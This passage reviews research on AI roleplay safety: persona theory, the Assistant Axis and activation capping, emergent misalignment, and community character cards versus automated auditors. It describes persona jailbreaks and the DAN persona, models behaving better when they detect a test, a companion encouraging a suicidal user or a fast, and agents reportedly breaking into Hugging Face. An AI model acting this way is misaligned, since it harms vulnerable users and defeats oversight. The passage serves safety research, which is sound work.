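Most people on both sides could probably accept an automatic filter that blocks a narrow category of text and reports it to nobody. They disagree about whether a person may read the blocked text. AI Dungeon's present system protects players from false accusations and prying staff, but it also means nobody will notice if a user describes real abuse of a real child. A company that takes that possibility seriously will find it hard to avoid some human review. It seems reasonable to allow review in a few grave cases, provided that the company tells users beforehand and they don't lose their accounts over a mistaken flag.

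That permission would not extend to research. AI Dungeon now reads unpublished play only when players allow it, for example by sending in a prompt with their feedback. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 244 of the Character.AI users agreed to donate their chats. People with something to hide are unlikely to donate theirs, so donated chats probably understate the worst uses.

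## Does behaviour in character tell us about the model?

Suppose a player shares a chat in which Silas Pike, the shipwrecker from the previous section, threatens to drown a customs officer. On one view, the chat shows only that the model can write the villain described on the character card. On the other view, the polite assistant is also a character that the developer created through training. If so, when the model plays Silas instead, it may not keep the limits the developer taught the assistant.

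Both sides accept that a model can produce many characters. They disagree about whether a developer's training affects all of them or mainly the default one.

### Role play all the way down

The best-known version of the first view is in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023). They argue that a chatbot is always playing some part, and that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" behind the parts. In their view, a user who gets a chatbot to make threats hasn't exposed its real nature, because its training text contains plenty of unpleasant people it can imitate.

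Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot without hidden notes doesn't pick one and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. They think characters work the same way. Many versions of Silas fit the chat so far, and each new line rules some of them out. If he gloats in one swipe and hesitates in the next, both versions fit the earlier chat and neither is the real Silas.

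Regenerating a reply can also help explain why a model said something false. If the answers vary widely, the model is probably making things up. If it repeats the same wrong answer, it may have learned something false, or it may be playing a liar. To tell these apart, a researcher can ask again in other conversations, because a liar has to fit the lie to what each listener already knows.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models that had not been post-trained, and they say it is unclear how post-training affects their argument. They also caution that a character with access to email or a bank account can do real damage, even if the model is only playing a role.

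### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), extends the idea to finished assistants. It proposes that a model learns many characters in its first stage of training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. Each training example is then evidence about what the assistant is like. If an example shows the assistant slipping a security hole into someone's code unasked, the assistant becomes more like a person who would do that, and it may turn malicious in conversations unrelated to code.

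What a model learns from an example depends heavily on the example's context. A child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully. Similarly, researchers have found that training a model on insecure code can make it broadly malicious, but training on the same code doesn't have this effect when the user's prompt explicitly requests insecure code.

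Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does. In one extreme view, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. In the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own aims that wears the assistant as a mask. They also consider a humanlike actor who plays the assistant, faithfully or not. Roleplay chats are unlikely to settle this, since a model that fits either extreme could write a character like Silas convincingly.

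There is some evidence that post-training causes the assistant's preferences to affect text beyond its own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in the user's voice in which a coin toss would decide whether the assistant got a probability question or a request to help poison a city's water. Asked to supply the result of the toss, Claude chose the side that led to the probability question 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the same model before post-training typically chose each side about half the time.

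The theory may be too flexible, though. In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, a critic argued that it could also have explained the opposite results. If training on insecure code had not made models malicious, its supporters could have said that most people who write such code are just careless. A co-author replied that the training examples looked deliberate, and pointed to a model that learned to use outdated bird names and then began answering as if it were the 19th century. The critic admitted that this was harder to explain away but still wanted predictions made in advance, which seems fair.

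### Measuring distance from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured where the assistant sits among the characters a model can play, using three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and compare the points for different characters.

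The team drew up 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard, a ghost and a swarm. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how the character viewed people who take credit for others' work. For each answer, another model judged whether the first had played the role fully, played it while still admitting to being an AI, or not played it. The team averaged the activations over the answers in which the model played the role, and called the result a role vector. They did the same for the default assistant.

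Next they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions were enough to capture 70% of the variation among roles. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. It ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the range from the consultants' end. On the other leading directions it was much nearer the middle.

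For the rest of their experiments, the team used a simpler definition that other researchers can apply to any open-weight model:

*v* = *a* − *r*

Here *a* is the assistant's average activation, *r* is the average of the vectors for all fully played roles, and *v* is the Assistant Axis. A reply's position is its projection onto *v*. A higher value means the reply is more like the assistant's.

The team then added or subtracted multiples of *v* while the models wrote, a technique called steering. When they steered Qwen away from the assistant and told it to be an economist, it stopped describing itself as a language model and wrote that it was born in São Paulo. When they steered further, Llama and Gemma began writing mystical, theatrical prose.

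The axis also works in models without post-training. Steering two of them towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. Developers therefore seem to have built the assistant largely from helpful human characters that the model had already learned. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, but the support isn't fully independent because Jack Lindsey worked on both projects.

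### What moves a model along the axis

To study persona drift, Lu and colleagues had three other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and gave the tested models no character to play. Drift was slight in coding and writing help but strong in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, where users confided distress or pressed the model to describe its own experience. Requests for a specific authorial voice also caused drift, while editing requests did not, which may explain why writing help looked stable overall.

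The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The team concluded that a model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. In one example, Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information and answered unethical questions in character. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had moved back to the assistant's usual range and refused a question about getting a fake passport in half of the repeated attempts. If this holds for roleplay, one practical question from Tom might move the model much of the way from Agnes, the lighthouse keeper, back to the assistant. But neighbouring messages in a conversation tend to be alike, so this analysis could miss an effect that builds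 up slowly over many messages.

The study included no community cards, and its roles came from short instructions that Claude wrote. A card is meant to move the model away from the assistant from the first reply, so a low reading for Agnes would mostly show that her card was working. The drift results are probably more relevant to companion characters, because users have the kind of emotional conversations with them that moved the study's models furthest from the assistant.

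Models may also behave differently in longer conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, even though coding had kept the models Lu tested steady. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Condensing the history did not reliably reverse the drift, but a single reminder of the intended persona largely restored the assistant's manner. Roleplayers use similar reminders for their characters when they put notes near the end of a prompt.

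A model in character may also keep much of the assistant persona. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined a small model, Gemma 3 4B, with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They compared the default assistant with four roleplay personas and with characters in stories that the model wrote on request. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every persona, including a dog named Poppy. With one exception, the features for the assistant's traits and identity were almost absent from the stories.

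This is good evidence against the idea that a roleplay character has nothing to do with the assistant. It also suggests that telling a model to be Agnes is different from asking it for a story about her. But the experiment used one-sentence personas and replies of only 50 tokens, so it can't show how much of the assistant remains after a detailed character card and thirty exchanges.

### Distance and harm

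In 2023, Shah and colleagues described a method called persona modulation, in which an attacker first gets the model to play someone willing to help with a harmful request. They had a language model write the personas, and GPT-4's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.5%.

Lu and colleagues took 1,100 combinations of persona and question from that earlier work, covering 44 kinds of harm. With the personas, their three models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when given the question alone. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate significantly, usually without an outright refusal. For example, Llama playing an eco-extremist suggested cyberattacks on businesses before steering and boycotts afterwards.

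Some of those harmful answers may be competent acting. One persona was an author who wanted to subjugate women, and Llama responded with the policies such a man would propose. A novelist might need that speech. A working answer about ransomware is different because an attacker could use it. The jailbreak rates count both kinds of answer, so although they show that personas weaken a model's limits, they don't measure how often the answers would help someone do harm.

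Another experiment separated the role from the harmful request by giving the model one of the 275 roles with an unrelated question, then asking one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring those figures suggests that distance accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation. Models that started near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

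The choice of character also made a big difference. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Moving away from the assistant persona seems to make harmful behaviour possible without making it likely, so a developer who treated every distant character as dangerous would flag many harmless ones.

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping, which changes the model's activations only when it has moved too far from the assistant. At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activation *h* with:

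*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

The term ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position on the axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *v* has length one and *τ* is 5, then at position 7 the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. At position 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and moves the model up to 5. The team set *τ* at the 25th percentile of the positions they recorded, which was close to the assistant's average position. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

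Capping cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Because the starting rates were so high, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers would still be harmful. The tests also didn't measure roleplay. A cap that holds the model near the assistant's average position would probably make Silas apologise more, which writers already complain about, so capping seems better suited to a crisis helpline than to a storytelling app.

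### What the card adds and what the model adds

Silas's behaviour comes partly from his card and partly from what the model would have written anyway. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the team that surveyed Character.AI users) presents a way to separate the two. The researchers stopped 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts partway through and had models play the characters from there. Whenever a character made a choice with consequences, they reran that moment without the persona but kept the character's name, location and factual memories, along with the story so far.

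A judging model placed each action on a five-step scale: yielding, holding, pressing, openly opposing someone, and using force, threats, theft or deception. The judge also decided which steps the persona called for, without seeing what the character had done.

The study covered 3,846 choices by six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In about three quarters of the choices analysed, the model's default action, chosen without the persona, was already consistent with the persona. The persona demonstrably moved the character to a different, fitting action in only 7 to 18% of choices, depending on the model. When the default action did not fit the persona, it was more often too cautious than too forceful.

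The characters still knew who they were. One, Isolde, believed that her own supremacy mattered more than any moral restraint, and she got full marks for her traits in every interview during the story. But when she had to act on that belief, she backed down, just as the model did without her persona. Only 7 of 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, while the human authors had resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 original stories. This gives some support to roleplayers who say that their villains lose their nerve. It also means that Silas behaving mildly is weak evidence that his card describes a mild character.

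The most interesting result for safety is that when a persona called for crossing a line, the models crossed it 80% of the time with the persona in place and 66% of the time without it. Much of the bad behaviour apparently came from the situation and the story so far, not just the persona. The persona's true effect could be larger than these figures suggest, because it had already influenced the story that the models read.

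The personas in this study came from books and scripts, not from card repositories, and no user was swiping or editing replies.

### Harmful characters that outlast the chat

A character card can make a model play a villain only while the card is in the prompt, but training can change the model's character permanently. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil and sycophancy, which they called persona vectors. They calculated each vector by subtracting the model's average activation without the trait from its average with the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that finding a vector this way can start from only a plain description of the trait. Developers can then monitor the trait or steer the model away from it. A vector for evil might distinguish the demon from the angel in cases where their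 distance from the assistant persona can't.

Marks and colleagues point out that instructions in a prompt and examples in training can push a model along the same trait directions. Playing a villain and becoming more villainous may therefore involve some of the same internal mechanisms. This strengthens the case for paying attention to roleplay, but it doesn't show that a chat with Silas harms the model, because the chat leaves the model's weights unchanged.

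The clearest evidence of lasting change comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in single subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user needed money quickly, a version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that largely controlled the misalignment. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Training on 200 good examples was enough to suppress the misalignment in a model previously trained on insecure code.

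In a related experiment, researchers rewarded reasoning models for bad answers. Some of these models then mentioned other personas in their written reasoning, including "DAN" (short for Do Anything Now), a jailbreak character users had shared since 2022. A character invented by hobbyists had apparently become one way for a later model to represent a misbehaving AI.

Harmful training seems to draw on personas that already exist in the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified a set of persona directions in one 14-billion-parameter model and blocked them during training on bad data. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size had no effect. But blocking the persona directions also kept the model from learning the narrow task, so the result is better as evidence about the cause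 than as a practical fix.

Training a model on stories about villains seems less risky than training it to answer people as a villain would. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features in four models, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make the models malicious, but training on question-and-answer pairs that an AI had written from the same material did. Roleplay logs are already exchanges, so anyone who trains on them should keep each character card with its chat, to show that the user asked for a villain.

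Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to play different people. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the range of characters a model can play can shrink while the assistant becomes more harmful. Roleplayers would be well placed to notice if all their characters began to sound alike, though they often make the same complaint about ordinary models.

### Telling acting from failure

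OpenAI and Anthropic both expect a model's rules or values to stay the same while it plays a role, so a researcher should look for behaviour that the role doesn't excuse.

The easiest test is whether a stranger could use the answer, taken out of the story, to hurt someone. If it is menacing but would not help anyone do harm, the model has probably just written a convincing villain.

Next, the researcher should ask whether the model responded to the player or to the player's character. Silas can sneer at Tom when Tom despairs on the rocks, but if the player writes that they themselves are thinking about suicide, the model should drop the part and respond to the person. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, a distressed user told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama encouraged them. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other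 people. Encouraging the user was a serious failure, even though it suited the devoted companion Llama had become.

When a player speaks only through a character, it is hard to judge whether a model that stays in character has failed, because the character's despair may or may not be the player's own. A researcher can send the message again with a clear note that it is about real life. If the model then responds properly, it had misread the situation the first time, which may still be dangerous. If it stays in character even then, it has clearly failed.

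Actions outside the chat count in the same way. If a model playing Silas has access to the player's bank account and moves money without permission, it has stolen the money, whereas describing Silas stealing a purse is only acting.

The model should also drop the character when the user ends the story or asks about something else. If Silas's contempt turns up in a later reply about a tax form, the role has affected behaviour it was never meant to cover. The same contempt in a new chat with no card or saved memory would be more worrying still, since nothing in the prompt could explain it.

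Finally, behaviour is more informative when nobody asked for it. Silas's cruelty shows mainly that the model can follow his card. If Agnes, who is gruff but decent, starts urging the player to cut off their real friends, the researcher should first check the whole prompt for a possible cause. They should then generate the reply many times with and without her personality, keeping the facts and the chat history. If she does it about equally often either way, the cause is probably the model or the conversation so far, and testing in a fresh chat can help show which. If she does it only when her personality is included, the researcher should next examine the card's wording.

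## Do character cards reveal failures that safety tests miss?

A developer that can tell whether a model is acting or failing may still not need roleplayers to find the failures. It has paid red teams and, at least for the models it hosts, its own user traffic. It can also use automated auditors, which are models that generate a user and a situation and then converse with the model under test. An auditor could generate a thousand characters overnight and keep a full record of what each one wrote.

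Anthropic released an auditor of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher gives it a seed, a short description of a scenario. One model then plays the user and simulates any tools, and another scores the transcript. Anthropic says testing a hypothesis this way takes only minutes of hands-on work, and it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 seeds. Two auditors ran every seed on each model, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per model. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* presents the current version as a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute's red team.

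Community reports look poor by comparison. A screenshot is usually a reply that someone picked for entertainment, without the settings or the full prompt. A developer would have to reconstruct the chat before learning anything from it, and would take on privacy and legal problems. Sceptics say the reports are redundant if an auditor finds the same failures.

This objection is strong against screenshots but weaker against character cards, because a card is a complete text that a researcher can load into any model, at fixed settings, as many times as they like. The useful comparison is therefore between hobbyists' characters and developers' existing tests.

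### The 16-platform study

The largest test of community-written characters is in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, which Wei, Zhang and Tyson presented at a security conference in February 2026. They chose 16 of the most visited character platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Chub AI. From each, they took 100 popular characters and 100 others at random from the default listing, for a total of 3,200.

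The questions came from SALAD-Bench, which merges several older safety tests. The researchers used the 5,000 questions that its makers call "attack enhanced", which are harder than the rest and cover 16 categories, including toxic content, fraud, privacy and risky financial advice. They split the 5,000 among the popular characters, 50 to each, then split them again among the random ones, so they asked each platform every question twice.

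The researchers started a new chat for each question. They asked the question twice in a row because some characters open with a fixed line whatever the user writes, and some platforms cut long answers short. They then joined the two answers, and an automated judge scored the result from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

The platforms gave unsafe responses 65.1% of the time on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general models that answered the same questions without a character. Rates on the platforms ranged from just under 39% to about 80%, while every general model stayed below 25%. The general models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4, all of which now have successors.

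General models almost never gave unsafe answers to questions about unfair representation or false beliefs, but the platforms did so about 60% of the time. A developer who tested only the default assistant persona would have thought these two problems were nearly solved. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content failed 46% of the adult-content questions.

The judge is unlikely to have created the gap. When Wei and colleagues labelled 500 answers themselves, the judge's labels matched theirs 85.2% of the time, and it flagged only about 4% more answers than they did.

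Asking twice could matter more, since it gives a character two chances to fail. The researchers used the same method for the general models but describe only one response per question. If those models had only one chance, adding a second that failed independently at the same rate would raise their failure rate from 17.7% to 1 − (1 − 0.177)², or about 32%, which is still half the platforms' rate.

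A bigger reservation is that the judge read the question and answer without the character's description, so it would count both a villain's bigoted speech and a usable plan for fraud as unsafe. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fiction needs unpleasant characters and say they don't want to eliminate every unsafe conversation. But 65.1% is not the share of answers that could help someone do harm, and the study doesn't report that share.

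### Which characters did worse

On all 16 platforms, characters' safety scores varied significantly more than they would by chance if all the characters on a platform were equally safe. Characters on the same platform often share a model and hidden instructions, so the character cards are the most likely cause of the extra variation.

To find out which cards did worse, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each character's traits from its tags, description and opening scene, then compared each character with its platform's average. Villains, criminals, sex workers and creators of adult content were more than 15 percentage points above that average. Cruel, vain or corrupt characters were about 13 points above it, and humble, optimistic or diplomatic ones were about 10 points below.

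A character's personality was strongly related to cruel speech, as expected, and also to almost every other category of harm, including fraud and illegal activities. A user who picks a rude character for the banter may therefore get one that is also more likely to explain how to commit a crime.

Popular characters had higher unsafe response rates than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on 8 of them and reached about 10 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason to avoid such measures. Popular characters may also be more likely to be villains or to allow adult content. Characters in adult mode gave unsafe responses more often on all nine platforms that offered both modes, and the difference was significant on five. Whatever the reason, a test of randomly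 chosen characters would understate how often most users encounter unsafe responses on those platforms.

The team also trained a classifier to find less safe characters from their popularity, adult mode and labelled traits. Its best F1 score was 0.81. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged characters that really are less safe, with recall *R*, the share of less safe characters that the classifier flags:

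F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The score is low if either one is low. If both were 81%, the classifier would find 81 of every 100 less safe characters, and 19 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

A platform that used this classifier should expect worse results. The researchers defined a less safe character as one whose unsafe response rate was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and a safer character as one whose rate was below the mean. They left out the characters in between, which were the hardest to classify. If the rates follow a bell curve, that removed about a third of the characters. Predictions for particular kinds of harm were also less accurate, with best F1 scores from 0.56 for defamation to 0.75 for security threats.

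Individual scores are also imprecise. If a character's true rate is 65%, its score on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so two characters with the same true rate can easily differ by 10 points by chance.

### Card, model or platform

The 47.4-point gap between the platforms and the general models has at least three possible causes. Only the platforms used character cards. Many platforms also fine-tune their models, meaning they train them further, to stay in character and talk more freely. Finally, a platform can add instructions that neither the user nor the researcher sees.

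If character cards cause most of the gap, every developer whose models run behind SillyTavern should worry, but if fine-tuning causes it, the result mainly concerns companies that retrain models for roleplay.

Humble and diplomatic characters had unsafe response rates only about 10 percentage points below their platforms' averages. That implies a rate of around 55%, three times that of the general models, so nasty cards can't explain most of the gap between the platforms and those models. Either playing any character at all has a large effect, or the platforms' models and instructions do.

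A fairly simple experiment would separate the card's effects from the model's. Researchers would ask a platform's model and the model it was made from the same questions, each with and without a card.

| | No card | Community card |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B |
| Platform's model | C | D |

Each letter stands for an unsafe response rate. B − A is the effect of the card on the original model, C − A is the effect of the platform's training, and D − B − C + A is any extra effect of combining them. These three add up to the whole gap, D − A.

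Wei and colleagues measured something close to A and D, although A should come from the model that the platform started with, not from an average of ten others. Suppose A is 17.7% and D is 65.1%, and the experiment gives 50% for B and 25% for C. The card would then account for 32.3 points, the training for 7.3 and the combination for 7.8. If B were 25% and C 50%, the card would account for 7.3 points and the training for 32.3. Both results fit the published study equally well.

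The researchers would have to keep the platform's hidden instructions the same in all four conditions, and could then repeat the experiment without those instructions. They would also need many cards, because with only a few, a single villain or saint could dominate the result. Outsiders can't run this experiment on most commercial platforms, because they have no access to the original model or can't remove the instructions. They could run it themselves with an open-weight roleplay model and the model its makers started from.

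In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B to play one role each. The average refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, with the largest drops for villainous roles. When they trained three small models on ten of the roles, refusals across three tests fell by 22 points for Llama, 13 for Qwen and 7 for Gemma, so how much roleplay training reduces refusals evidently depends on the model.

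Zhao and colleagues also gave the original Llama a role in its prompt instead of training it. They measured how well it acted but not how often it refused, so this experiment doesn't provide a value for B. The persona jailbreaks that Lu and colleagues tested provide only a rough upper limit, because an attack generated those personas to get harmful answers, and most hobbyists don't write their cards for that purpose.

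Both a persona and roleplay training can substantially weaken a model's limits, but nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes when the character comes from an ordinary community card.

### What a single question misses

Every chat in the 16-platform study ended after one repeated question. Wei and colleagues suggest longer conversations as a next step, and two 2026 studies have tried them with simulated users.

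*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) gave personas to the users rather than the characters. The nine simulated users had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an attachment to the misogynistic incel subculture. A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable description of each user, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played them.

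Each simulated user first made small talk with Replika, the companion app, to give the account some history, then worked through risky scenarios of up to 15 turns. A second program checked every message before it was sent and could have it rewritten if it didn't sound like that user. This produced 1,674 exchanges.

Overall, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when users with an eating disorder wanted to make up for having eaten, but it was zero in the four scenarios written specifically for anxiety. Replika was rarely hostile, and about 91% of its replies supported or echoed the user. But when a user said they intended to do something risky, 71.8% of its supportive replies were harmful. When one user planned not to eat for a whole day, Replika promised to help them stick to the plan.

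The same users had 1,586 exchanges on Character.AI, where 35.7% of replies were harmful. This figure is not comparable to the 65.1% from the 16-platform study, because that study used deliberately difficult questions, while the 35.7% counts ordinary replies in a conversation.

The overall rates are also uncertain. GPT-5 labeled which replies were harmful, and its labels matched human labels on 86.8% of a sample of 250. If about 15% of that sample was harmful, labeling every reply harmless would have matched about 85%. The large differences between scenarios are more convincing than the averages.

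The main lesson from character cards is that failures depend on the user as well as the character. A card that describes a devoted friend might look safe. The character can pass a test made of openly harmful questions and still encourage a vulnerable user to starve themselves.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the user, the character and the length of the conversation. GPT-4o wrote 1,300 descriptions of users, a companion character to suit each one, and a scenario to test for a particular harm. The harms fell into 13 categories, some general, such as hate speech, and others specific to relationships, such as control and manipulation. Gemini 3.8 Flash then played the user and pushed the character towards the harm. The model playing the character received only its card and the conversation.

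The team tested ten models in separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. On average, the harmful behaviour appeared in 9.80% of one-turn conversations, 19.71% at three turns, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven. The models varied widely. At seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 5.39% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 57.91%. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed closely with human labels (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

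A longer conversation has more replies that could go wrong, so a higher failure rate in longer ones does not by itself show that models become less safe as a conversation goes on. If every reply had an independent 9.80% chance of failing, 51% of seven-turn conversations would fail, far more than actually did. Liao and colleagues also recorded where the first failure occurred in the seven-turn conversations that failed. Their combined figures imply that roughly 4.6% of all seven-turn conversations first failed at the opening reply, about 5.6% at each of the second and third replies, 3.9% at each of the fourth and fifth, and 2.2% at each of the sixth and seventh.

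New failures were therefore becoming rarer by the end, perhaps because the weakest characters had already failed. That is mildly reassuring about very long chats, although seven turns is too short to show what happens by the thirtieth exchange with Agnes. But a test that stopped after one reply would have missed about five in six of the failures in those conversations.

The study's results also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. GPT-5.6 Luna did best overall but failed 27% of the tests for infidelity. Many roleplayers would enjoy an unfaithful lover in a story and be annoyed if the model refused to write one. But the same behaviour could hurt someone who relies on the character for comfort.

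*CompanionSafe* gives the sceptics some of their best evidence. It found many in-character failures without using any cards from a repository. The team then trained a filter on those failures and tested it, without further training, on real companion conversations. Its average F1 across categories was 41.52 out of 100, compared with 23.34 for its base model, so the machine-written conversations evidently resembled real ones in some ways. But the filter scored 68.31 on machine-written conversations it had not seen. Some of that gap may come from differences in labelling, but real conversations probably also contain harms, or ways of expressing them, that the machine-written ones lack.

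### What automated auditors still need

An auditor needs someone to tell it what to look for. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) shows both this limit and the method's power. It concerns the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The researchers gave an auditor short descriptions of the misbehaviour at each of four steps, and it elicited all four in a different model, GLM 5.2. Some steps took many more attempts than others, so the range of behaviour an auditor can elicit seems to grow with the computing power it uses. But the misbehaviour was already known by then, and reproducing a known failure is easier than thinking of it beforehand. Roleplayers are supposed to be good at discovering failures unprompted.

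*RoleBreak* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies characters that answer questions they shouldn't be able to answer, and it gives a small example of how narrow preparation leaves gaps. A model playing Beethoven had learned to refuse questions about programming, and it declined to write a sorting algorithm. But it explained plate tectonics, and it wrote the code when asked the programming question in Chinese.

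The team built 1,013 such questions for 50 characters. Some were outside the character's knowledge, some were in another language, and some exploited gaps or contradictions in the character's description. The nine systems tested broke character in 40 to 64% of their answers. Teaching the model to refuse helped somewhat but made the stories less coherent. Having the model write extra narration worked better, cutting the rate for GPT-3.5 from 48% to 36% and slightly improving coherence.

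*RoleBreak* shows that training against the failures someone has thought of can leave very similar ones untouched, so a wide variety of characters and questions is valuable whoever writes them. The models it tested are old, and despite the word "jailbreak" in its title, it doesn't measure harm. A typical failure is Beethoven explaining geology, which hurts nobody.

Safety tests can also underestimate risk because auditor models play malicious users poorly. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditors, when asked to play a user who wants to cause a catastrophe, either refuse or fail to get harmful work out of the target. Developers can fix this by building more willing auditors, as *ANCHOR* sets out to do, so any advantage hobbyists have here is not permanent.

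A harder problem is that models often notice they are being tested. In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic warns that a model which recognises an evaluation may behave better than it would in real use. The team rewrote the seeds and added a filter that made the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models remarked on being tested, with a median reduction of 47.3%. But they also made opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some models missed them altogether, so a low rate of misbehaviour became harder to interpret.

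The model has much less reason to suspect a test when a real person is chatting with Agnes. This may be the most distinctive feature of community evidence, but it comes from the whole conversation, not from the card. If a researcher loads Agnes into a test and has a machine play Tom, half of the conversation is artificial again.

Some test builders already combine sources. The scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) come partly from the automated auditor Petri and a related tool, Bloom, and partly from people who drew on documented incidents and their own red teaming. People also reviewed every machine-written scenario. Anthropic, which developed Petri, invites outsiders to contribute seeds to it because a more diverse collection is more likely to reveal unknown failures.

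### Hobbyists' characters against invented ones

The closest existing comparison concerns the attacker's persona, not the character's. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as a particular person might phrase them, then tested the rewritten requests on six models. They wrote four personas by hand and had a model generate others to suit each request.

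| Persona used to rewrite the requests | Success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist, by hand | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother, by hand | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor, by hand | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts, generated | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users, generated | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The fourth handwritten persona, a political strategist, raised the success rate by 37%. The most and least successful personas were both written by hand, while the generated ones did fairly well and produced more varied requests. Four personas are far too few to show that people write better ones, but they suggest that an average success rate could be misleading, because a collection of mostly useless cards would still be worth having if a few revealed new failures.

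Deng and colleagues caution that generated personas can be stereotypical and fall far short of the variety of real people. But when 11 professional testers wrote their own personas, all of them were surprised by the requests the program generated from those personas, and said they would not have thought of going in those directions. People and programs seem to miss different things, which is a reason to use both.

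No published study appears to have compared community-written cards with machine-written ones on the same model. Such a study would need to sample both popular and random cards from repositories, excluding any that are illegal or that the researchers lack permission to use. A model would then generate an equal number of new cards, matched for length, genre and the character's general morals. The researchers shouldn't give it the community cards beforehand, although its training data probably includes some, which would make the two sets more alike.

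The same simulated users would then talk to every character for the same number of turns. The researchers would also run the scenarios with no card, generate several replies at each point and keep them all. Judges would decide whether each reply was harmful without knowing who wrote the card, and would separate replies that could help someone do harm from those that merely play a villain convincingly. The two approaches should also have equal budgets, including the time people spend collecting and checking cards.

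The researchers should group the failures into distinct kinds and count the kinds that only one set of cards revealed. The average unsafe response rate would be the wrong measure of success, because a developer learns only one thing from a thousand cards that all reveal the same weakness.

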